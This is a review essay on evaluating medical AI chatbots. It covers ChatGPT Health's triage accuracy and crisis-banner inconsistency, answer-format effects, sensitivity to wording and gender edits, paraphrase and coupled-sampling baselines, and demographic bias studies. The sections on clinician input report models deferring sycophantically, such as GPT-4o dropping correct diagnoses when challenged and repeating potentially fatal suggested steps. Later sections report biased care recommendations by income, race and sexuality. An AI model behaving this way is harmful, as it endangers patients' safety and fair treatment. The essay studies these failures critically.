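ChatGPT Health can also display a banner below its answer with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, but for none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results are no reason to withhold the link, so this change was unwarranted and could have serious consequences.

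On 27 January the team ran a larger test with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again with and without test results. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, all from four of the 14 vignettes. Senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The counts give little support to that description. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the person had identified a method and in 23 of 96 when the person had active thoughts but no method, and each total came from a single scenario. The team also acknowledges in its reply to the reviewers that it found no systematic relationship with severity. The alerts are more safely described as inconsistent, which is still a serious problem in a safety feature.

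Users could not have relied on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict whether its triage was correct among responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) later tested other chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes. These chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

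### Does the answer format cause the errors?

The test message told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information given and to answer with one letter, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. In March 2026 David Fraile Navarro and two colleagues argued that this exam-style format, not the models' ability, caused the triage failures. The current version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a second experiment and draws a more cautious conclusion.

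The first experiment tested five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 17 scenarios that the researchers prepared themselves. In the constrained condition, which copied the exam-style instructions, the models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time. In the naturalistic condition, they received messages in a patient's style with no instructions about the answer, and two language models converted the free-text replies into letters. Accuracy rose to 70.1%.

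The effect was far larger in one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Because these scenarios differed from the original ones, the second experiment used Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes, in the reference version only. Six models answered them in four formats. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2.

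| Message and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original message with all its instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the results worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. They attribute much of the free-text "under-triage" to scoring. Every such answer was scored as level C ("within 24–48 hours"), but the typical advice was to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a ketone test came back high. The scale has no level between C and "now" for such advice. Because the models wrote a new answer in each format, the experiment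 can't separate changes in the advice from the effect of scoring.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

A related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the activations of three smaller open models to find where the format has its effect. A simple classifier trained on these activations separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats while a model was reading the case. The signal was weaker when the model was about to produce a letter. This suggests that the models represented the urgency but lost some of that information before answering. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the format did not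 affect accuracy consistently, since free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two.

The critique therefore casts considerable doubt on the 52% figure, but much less on the finding about the relative's remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same format with and without the remark, so the format alone can't explain why the advice shifted more often when the remark was included. Another format might still make the effect larger or smaller.

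Fraile Navarro and colleagues' data include a small retest of the relative's remark, using the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for DKA in eight of eight versions without the remark but only one of eight with it, and for asthma in five of eight without it and two of eight with it. The remark had not increased under-triage of clear cases in ChatGPT Health, but the Opus results show that it can in another model, with a clear shift towards less urgent care.

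Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the crisis banners, which are part of the ChatGPT Health product. They could not use that product in their region, so they tested the kinds of model that underlie it.

OpenAI also objected to the method. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on safety. The point about follow-up questions is fair, and it also applies to Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiments, which stopped after one reply too. These researchers recommend testing models with scripted patient answers to follow-up questions. Such a test would also suit studying the effect of the relative's remark, since a good doctor would ask what the relative had seen.

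### When another person's opinion is evidence

A reassuring opinion is evidence to the extent that the person would be less likely to offer it in an emergency. Probability theory gives the size of the appropriate update:

odds of an emergency after the remark = odds before × P(remark | emergency) / P(remark | no emergency)

Suppose a borderline patient has a 50% chance of needing emergency care. A relative who tends to reassure everyone says "it's nothing" in 50% of emergencies and 60% of other cases, so the relative's remark lowers the chance to 45% (0.5/(0.5 + 0.6)). A nurse who has examined the patient says it in 10% of emergencies and 90% of other cases, so the nurse's remark lowers the chance to 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same words should count for much more from the nurse than from the relative. If the relative knows only what the patient has already told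 the chatbot, the relative's remark should count for almost nothing.

A small change in borderline advice after a relative's remark is therefore not always an error. It is harder to justify making the advice more urgent after a reassuring remark, unless the model has reason to think that the speaker habitually plays things down. *BayesBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer such habits, using simulated patients who report their symptoms accurately, exaggerate them or minimise them. The model has to estimate both the patient's reporting style and the urgency of the case.

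A doctor's opinion usually deserves more weight than a relative's, but doctors can be wrong. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), mainly from Stanford and Microsoft, tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran the models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

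When the reasoning came from an expert, the share of lists that included the correct final diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, and it rose significantly in all 21 configurations. But the expert's own list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its list by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell copying from better reasoning.

Misleading reasoning, which left out the correct diagnosis, lowered the rate at which models included it by 5.4 points on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, some of which independent clinicians judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

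In another test, a clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in every case where it had been wrong, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97.0% of the time. It responded to the disagreement and hardly at all to whether the clinician was right. GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted 86.4% of the correct suggestions and 45.7% of the wrong ones. With more reasoning, it accepted only about 6% of the wrong suggestions, but also only about 26% of the correct ones. A test that used only wrong suggestions would have shown the improvement but not the increase in missed corrections.

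Most models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the argument. In 20 of the 21 configurations, they followed a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than an implausible one. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician merely asserted the wrong one (73.9% of cases) than when the clinician gave reasons for it (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative.

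A clinician's opinion should also count for less when the clinician is unsure, and models can take this into account when told. The researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, and tested it on GPT-5 without extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three regained the accuracy in listing the correct diagnosis that they had lost to misleading reasoning, and they kept the benefit of expert reasoning. They also repeated far fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful steps, but GPT-5 did not reliably repeat fewer of the potentially fatal ones.

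## How much of a change comes from the wording

Unlike a relative's reassurance, which is at least weak evidence about a patient, a typo or an extra space is no evidence at all, so advice that changes after such an edit has changed for no good reason. Wording may also affect the results of other tests. A tester who swaps a patient's sex has to change some words, and the new words may affect the answer regardless of what they say about the patient.

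### Typos, tone and gender markers

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI models' advice changed after nine kinds of edit to patients' messages. It used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which the patient's sex could matter. Simple programs added typos, spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all lower or upper case. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, swapped or removed gender markers and rewrote messages in "uncertain" language ("kind of", "maybe") or "colourful" language ("wow", "really"). Most edits represented a group of patients. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, typos and extra spaces imitate the writing of people with limited English or little experience with technology, and uncertain language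 imitates that of people with health anxiety.

Four models answered each message three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama 3 8B then read the answers and recorded whether each one advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. The researchers also repeated the unedited messages, to see how often the advice changed by chance, and reported each result as the excess over that rate. For the question about managing at home, the excess in percentage points was:

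| Edit | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to self-care | Changed to self-care against clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
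| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had clinicians' answers, so it can exceed the one before it. The "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" that MIT News reported includes changes in either direction. Switches to self-care rose by less, 4.6 points on average according to the paper and 3.8 by a simple mean of the nine rows. The rise for typos was not statistically significant.

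Putting a message in lower case moved advice towards self-care as often as swapping the patient's gender did. Lower case gives no information about gender, so the models may have been reacting to the text changing and not to what the change meant. In a second experiment, models diagnosed 1,333 cases presented as vignettes, conversations or summaries. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for every combination of seven edits and four formats, which fits this explanation. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the disparities to "overall brittleness" and not to consistent effects of particular edits.

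Models appear less sensitive to changes in wording in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026), which tested three models on text with typos, missing words or words replaced by others that sound alike. In 151 of 270 conditions, performance either improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. Missing words lowered performance the most. But the tasks were classifying text and answering questions about medical notes, and the scores were averages, which can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Overall accuracy on the patient messages in *The Medium is the Message* didn't change, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

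### Comparing models with medical students

People may also react to the wording of a message, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares them with models on 800 texts. Of these, 500 came from 100 patient messages, each in its original form and in four edited versions, with gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language added or colourful language added. The other 300 presented 100 clinical cases as a written vignette, a conversation between two AI agents, and an AI summary of that conversation. Four models and 36 medical students answered the same three yes-or-no questions about self-care, clinic visits and medical resources. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

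The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than they affected the students. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. They took higher values to mean more stable decisions.

Mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, and the models' answers varied little. They almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or referral. Suppose a model says yes to 99 of 100 messages and gives exactly the same answers after an edit. Its mutual information is only 0.056 (in natural-log units). A group of students that says yes half the time and changes a fifth of its answers, switching from yes to no as often as from no to yes, has a mutual information of 0.193. The students would score as more stable than the model, even though the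 model changed none of its answers.

For the conversations and summaries, the researchers counted changed answers directly, and the students changed theirs more than the models did. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original vignette. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, which would make some of these changes reasonable.

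The design also made the students look more changeable than they were. Different students read the two versions of each case, so some of the apparent changes were disagreements between people, and the students agreed only modestly even on the same text. Because one bias makes the models look unstable and another does the same to the students, the study can't establish which group is more sensitive to gender and style.

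### Every edit is a compound treatment

In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to gender comes from wording. They gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 919 medical exam vignettes with questions about diagnosis in which the patient's sex should not matter. Swapping the patient's sex changed 137 answers (14.9%), and rewording a sentence without changing the patient's sex changed 130 (14.1%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not by itself strong evidence of gender bias.

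An edit that changes what a text says also changes its tokens, and either change could affect the model's output. Replacing "he" with "she" changes what the text says about the patient, but it also gives the model a token that occurs with a different frequency and in different contexts in its training data. Researchers in causal inference call such an intervention a compound treatment. The result of a test can therefore depend on which wording the tester chose.

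Drug trials face a similar problem, because a patient who takes a pill receives both the drug and the experience of being treated. Researchers give other patients a placebo to measure the effect of that experience. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase in much the same way. They attribute an effect to the patient's sex only if swapping the sex changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

Swapping the patient's sex changed 7.4% of the answers from a larger DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, while paraphrasing changed 6.0%. The difference, about 13 vignettes, was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so by this standard the model did react to the patient's sex. The smaller model's result therefore doesn't hold for all models.

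Every flipped answer in this experiment means that the model was wrong at least once, because the correct diagnosis stayed the same. A patient who gets the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a paraphrase would have caused the same error. The paraphrase baseline does change the likely remedy, because training the smaller model to ignore gender would do little if almost any rewording can flip its answers.

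### Matching the length of the edit

A fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues paraphrased patient messages to different degrees and found that changing 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers about self-care, while changing 60% flipped 14%. A light paraphrase would therefore overstate the effect of a heavy edit, and a heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of a light one.

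The researchers measure the size of an edit by counting how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited text, then dividing by the length of the original. That percentage is the target for the paraphrase. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a paraphrase, is given the percentage it changed and tries again, up to 50 times, until it comes within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt gets that close, the researchers normally keep the closest one that changes less than the target.

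One message in the study, from a 28-year-old woman, includes the line "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, calling the ache "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense."

The method worked well for small edits but poorly for large ones. Of 157 paraphrases with targets of 5% or less, 153 came close enough. Of 196 with targets above 20%, only 43 did, and the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average. Nearly all of these paraphrases were meant to match edits that used uncertain or colourful language. In MedPerturb, those two edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the message contained. The colourful version of the sneezing message needed 222 token changes, almost four times the number of tokens in the original.

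The researchers also tried a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to each message. Colourful language flipped more answers about self-care than this addition did, by 26 percentage points in the smaller of two Llama models and 10 points in the larger one. When colourful language was compared with the matched paraphrase instead, the differences were 17 points and 2 points. Much of the apparent effect of style therefore came from how much text had changed.

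### Three ways to measure a change

The flip rate counts only changes in the final answer. If a model's probability of recommending a clinic visit falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "clinic" and the flip rate doesn't register the shift. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P is the model's set of probabilities before the edit, Q the set after it, and M the average of the two, then

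JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In the example, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two sums come to 0.024 and 0.018, so the JSD is their average, 0.021.

JSD gives the size of a shift but not its direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

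Δ = β × d + error

Here Δ is the change in the log-odds of an answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the alternative. If the probability falls from 95% to 85%, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73, so Δ is −1.21. The tester sets d to +1 when changing a man to a woman and −1 when changing a woman to a man. A negative β means that the model recommends the clinic less readily for women.

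The next table applies all three measures to invented pairs of patients. The percentages are the model's probability of recommending a clinic visit, and the model always gives its more probable answer.

| Man becomes woman | Woman becomes man | Answers flipped | Average JSD | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 85% to 95% | 0 of 2 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 95% to 85% | 95% to 85% | 0 of 2 | 0.021 | 0 |
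| 55% to 45% | 45% to 55% | 2 of 2 | 0.007 | −0.40 |

In the first row, the model recommends the clinic less readily for women, and only the regression shows this. In the second row, the probability falls by the same amount whichever way the sex changes, which suggests that the edit itself caused the shift. JSD doesn't distinguish these two cases. The third row has the highest flip rate but the lowest JSD. The probability moves by 10 points in every row, but a move of that size near 50% can flip the answer, even though it produces a lower JSD than the same move near 0% or 100%.

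Yang and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for detecting an effect and regression for finding its direction. In their simulations, when 99 of 100 original answers were the same, mutual information never detected an effect of any size, while JSD still detected effects. JSD requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it suits short answers better than open-ended advice.

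### What remained of the MedPerturb result

Yang and colleagues then applied the paraphrase baseline to the 100 patient messages from MedPerturb. They tested four edits on three questions with two Llama models and five measures, for a total of 120 tests. With that many tests, some will come out positive by chance, so they required a p-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05.

Only five of the 120 tests met this threshold, all involving colourful language and the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They amount to two findings, because three were different measures of one effect on advice about self-care and the other two measured an effect on advice about clinic visits. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect on either model. In the same paper, most of the apparent demographic effects in two other datasets also disappeared after comparison with the baseline, though a small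 gender effect in a third remained.

The method may have found so little because it was too strict, so the researchers ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. For the smaller model, one of the five measures barely reached significance (p = 0.046) and the other four did not. These controls show that the method can detect a very large effect and seldom finds one where none should exist, but they don't show that it would detect a subtle bias in 100 messages.

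Small samples seriously limit these results. With 100 messages, one changed answer moves the flip rate by a percentage point. Even the comparison on 919 vignettes is imprecise. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference between the gender swap and the paraphrase could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. The non-significant result therefore doesn't rule out that swapping gender has a larger effect than paraphrasing, and an extra 3% of wrong diagnoses would matter to patients.

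The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. "Fairly intense" is arguably stronger than "somewhat intense". The long paraphrase of the sneezing message adds a description of the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and a question about whether the problem is urgent. Neither is in the original, and a doctor might reasonably respond to both. A paraphrase that changes the medical facts rightly changes some answers, which raises the baseline and makes real effects of gender or style harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical text is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. The paraphrases that changed too little text set the baseline too low, which makes the absence of significant effects more convincing but the findings on colourful language slightly less so.

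The reanalysis also doesn't settle the most worrying claim in *The Medium is the Message*, that edits shift advice towards self-care, because the tests on MedPerturb measured how much the answers changed, not in which direction. Such a shift could come from general instability. Llama 3.1 8B recommended self-care for only 10% of the unedited messages, so an edit that made its answers more erratic would have many more chances to turn a "no" into a "yes" than the reverse. Testing this would require counting how often matched paraphrases shift advice towards self-care.

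### Wording noise and sampling noise

A model's recommendation can change when a tester paraphrases the prompt (wording noise) or repeats it exactly (sampling noise). *The Medium is the Message* controlled only for sampling noise.

Yang and colleagues ran each MedPerturb prompt ten times and checked whether responses to the edited and original versions differed by more than repetition would explain. They differed by more than that in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. A tester who had controlled only for sampling noise would have reported 14 effects instead of two. The paraphrase test also uses different statistics and is more demanding, so comparing against a paraphrase instead of a repeated prompt may not fully explain the drop from 14 to two.

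Running a prompt more times reduces the uncertainty from sampling noise, so an average over 1,000 runs is more precise than an average over ten. Extra runs don't reduce wording noise, because they all use the same words. Reducing wording noise requires testing more versions of the prompt.

### Reusing the same random draws

Coupled sampling is another way to remove sampling noise. It gives the model the same random draws before and after an edit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) present independently developed versions of it.

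Both build on a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token, the system takes the natural logarithm of the token's probability and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It then outputs the token with the highest total. This procedure selects each token with exactly its original probability. Because all the randomness comes from the added numbers, a tester can save them and use them again.

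Suppose a model gives "clinic" a probability of 0.6 and "home" 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 for "clinic" and 0.9 for "home". The first row below shows the original answer. The other two show the answers when an edit changes the probabilities but the random numbers stay the same.

| Probability of clinic / home | Total for clinic | Total for home | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02 | Home |
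| 0.65 / 0.35 | −0.43 + 0.2 = −0.23 | −1.05 + 0.9 = −0.15 | Home |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | −0.22 + 0.2 = −0.02 | −1.61 + 0.9 = −0.71 | Clinic |

With these draws, the answer switches to "clinic" once the probability of "clinic" passes about 0.67. An edit that left the probability below that level would not have changed the answer for this patient on this run.

Resampling shows that the edit raises the share of "clinic" answers from 60% to 65%, which is what a tester needs to judge the model's general behaviour, but it can't establish whether the edit changed a particular answer. If the tester runs the original and edited prompts once each with fresh draws, the answers will differ 47% of the time (0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65), mostly by chance. With shared draws they differ only 5% of the time, always because the edit turned "home" into "clinic". Coupled sampling, which uses shared draws, therefore lets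 the tester find out whether a model that told a particular patient to stay at home would have said the same if the message had been different. In Pearl's terms, this is a counterfactual question, while resampling addresses an interventional one.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can recreate the draws later. Ravfogel and colleagues start from text the model has already produced and draw random numbers consistent with its tokens. They use this method to study changes to the model itself. They found, for example, that adjusting how a model represents gender also altered its completions of unrelated sentences.

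The answer to the counterfactual question depends partly on how the system turns random numbers into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling procedures can give every token the same probability and still disagree about what a particular run would have produced after an edit. In the example, a fresh run after the smaller edit gives "home" 35% of the time, but a run that reuses the random draws behind an original "home" gives it 87.5% of the time. Beckers objects to this preference for the original answer, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) identifies it as a general feature of the method.

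Coupled sampling also doesn't remove wording noise. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and let the model continue from there with the same random draws. The new story matched the original at first and then diverged. In the original, the captain finds treasure, but it fades away and she ends up alone. In the new version, she wishes for her lost love and he returns. Sampling noise can't explain the new ending, but the result doesn't show that the model associates the name Maeve with happier stories, because removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed the story too.

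## Patients and job applicants whose race, sex or income changes

Researchers test models for bias by changing the name, race or income in a patient's chart or a job application.

The idea behind many of these tests is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed in 2017. As Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, explain it, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. In symbols:

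P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and x is everything else known about the person. Ŷ(a′) is the decision this person would have received as a member of a′, and the equation must hold for every possible decision y. Both sides of the equation start from facts about an actual person, so the question belongs to the third of Pearl's levels.

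### Changing a label and changing a life

A person of another race or sex would probably have had a different life, with different schools, jobs, income and health, but a text edit changes only the label. Suppose a woman's CV shows a two-year gap after the birth of a child, and an employer's software rejects everyone with such a gap. Swapping her name for a man's leaves the gap, so the software rejects both versions and passes the test. If she had been a man, she might have had no gap and not been rejected, so the decision isn't counterfactually fair.

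Taken literally, the full definition of counterfactual fairness can count a correct medical dose as unfair. The 50 kg man who needed 1,500 units of heparin would probably have weighed less if he had been born female, so his correct dose would have been lower. A label swap is the better standard here because it keeps the weight at 50 kg, so the dose should stay the same.

Label swaps test whether a model reacts to the label itself, which is a narrower test than counterfactual fairness. When researchers use names to signal race, the effect of race is hard to isolate because a first name can also suggest age, class or religion.

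### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models read 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically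 indicated.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports how much each kind of recommendation changed. It used 500 cases, 23 labelled groups and an unlabelled control version of each case. For each model, the researchers scaled the answers from 0 to 100% and calculated how far each group's average was from the control, in either direction. The table gives the mean distance for the least and most affected models.

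| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| How much further testing? | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
| Outpatient care, observation, ward or intensive care? | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Mental health assessment? | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

Mental health assessments account for most of the effect. The figures for the other three questions are small, and chance may explain much of them. They ignore the direction of each difference, so random differences don't cancel out, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for variation between runs. However, they did find some small effects when they pooled the models' results, such as more testing for high-income patients, and the main differences in the journal version remained statistically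 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no mental health assessment for the unlabelled patient but recommended one when the chart described the patient as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. They also recommended one when it described the patient as heterosexual, and the heterosexual label had the same effect in four of the five published examples. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from mentioning sexuality at all. Doctors seldom record that a patient with back pain is heterosexual, so a model may treat the detail as relevant. Even so, the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

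GPT-4o withdrew 24 of 40 unwarranted assessments when the team challenged them. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. That figure probably comes from 20 of the 30 cases in this small test in which the model had openly cited the patient's identity. The withdrawals are weak evidence that the model recognised a mistake, because in the test by Lopez and colleagues GPT-4o also gave up nearly all its correct diagnoses when a clinician objected.

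The direction of these biases may differ for other complaints and newer models. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 cases of dizziness. This time the models referred homeless patients for mental health care less often and recommended brain imaging for low-income patients more often. A hospital therefore couldn't correct for bias with a fixed adjustment for each group.

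### Separating the name, the gender and the noise

The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of race or gender, but its sample was too small to rule out a large one. *EQUITRIAGE*, a much larger study by Young and Matthews, uses 9,346 pairs of short charts built from real emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names typical of each patient's race and gender. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", while the complaint, vital signs and medications stay the same. Five models, run at temperature zero, rated each chart's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

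The models also read blinded charts, which left out the name, gender and age. Young and Matthews treat blinding as a possible remedy for bias, but it also measures how much the answers vary by chance. The charts in each pair differ only in name and gender, so they are identical once blinded, and any difference between the two answers must be noise.

| Model | Level changed, name and gender swapped | Level changed, identical blinded charts | Pairs rating the woman less urgent, per pair rating the man less urgent |
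|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate in the first column exceeds 5%, a threshold they set in advance. But DeepSeek's and Mistral's answers changed about as often when the charts were identical, so their flip rates aren't evidence that they react to gender. Neither is Nemotron's. The identical charts give only a rough estimate of noise, since a model may be less certain when it doesn't know the patient's age, but the 5% threshold clearly understates the noise in some models. It fits Gemini better, since only two answers changed when the researchers sent it 499 full, unedited charts twice.

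The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should disadvantage women and men about equally often. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 means that the woman got the less urgent level in roughly 765 pairs and the man in 356. The difference is about 4% of all pairs. Among patients with chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. On the blinded charts, the ratio fell to 1.00, as it should if only noise remained.

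Young and Matthews also changed the gender and the name separately to find out which part of the edit mattered. When they changed only the gender, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57, so the gender label had an effect of its own. When they changed only the name, to another typical of the same race and gender, the ratio was 1.02, which favoured neither sex.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender altered 19.2% of its answers and changing only the name altered 18.5%, yet changing both altered just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender make the answer more stable. But they ran the single changes through a different provider from the original charts, which may account for some of the extra altered answers. Removing the name and gender on that provider altered a similar share, 18.0%, which is consistent with the provider having an effect.

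The researchers also conclude that age accounts for some of DeepSeek's bias against women. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed the age too. But the difference between these ratios can't show what age contributes, because the first compares each original chart, which still states the gender, with a stripped version, while the second compares two stripped charts.

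### When identity is a relevant condition

If a model's recommendation changes when a person's race, sex or income is changed, the new recommendation is unwarranted only if that detail is irrelevant to the question. Young and Matthews left 22 charts out of the comparison because those charts concerned pregnancy or conditions specific to one sex, such as prostate complaints. In many other cases, it is less clear whether the detail is relevant.

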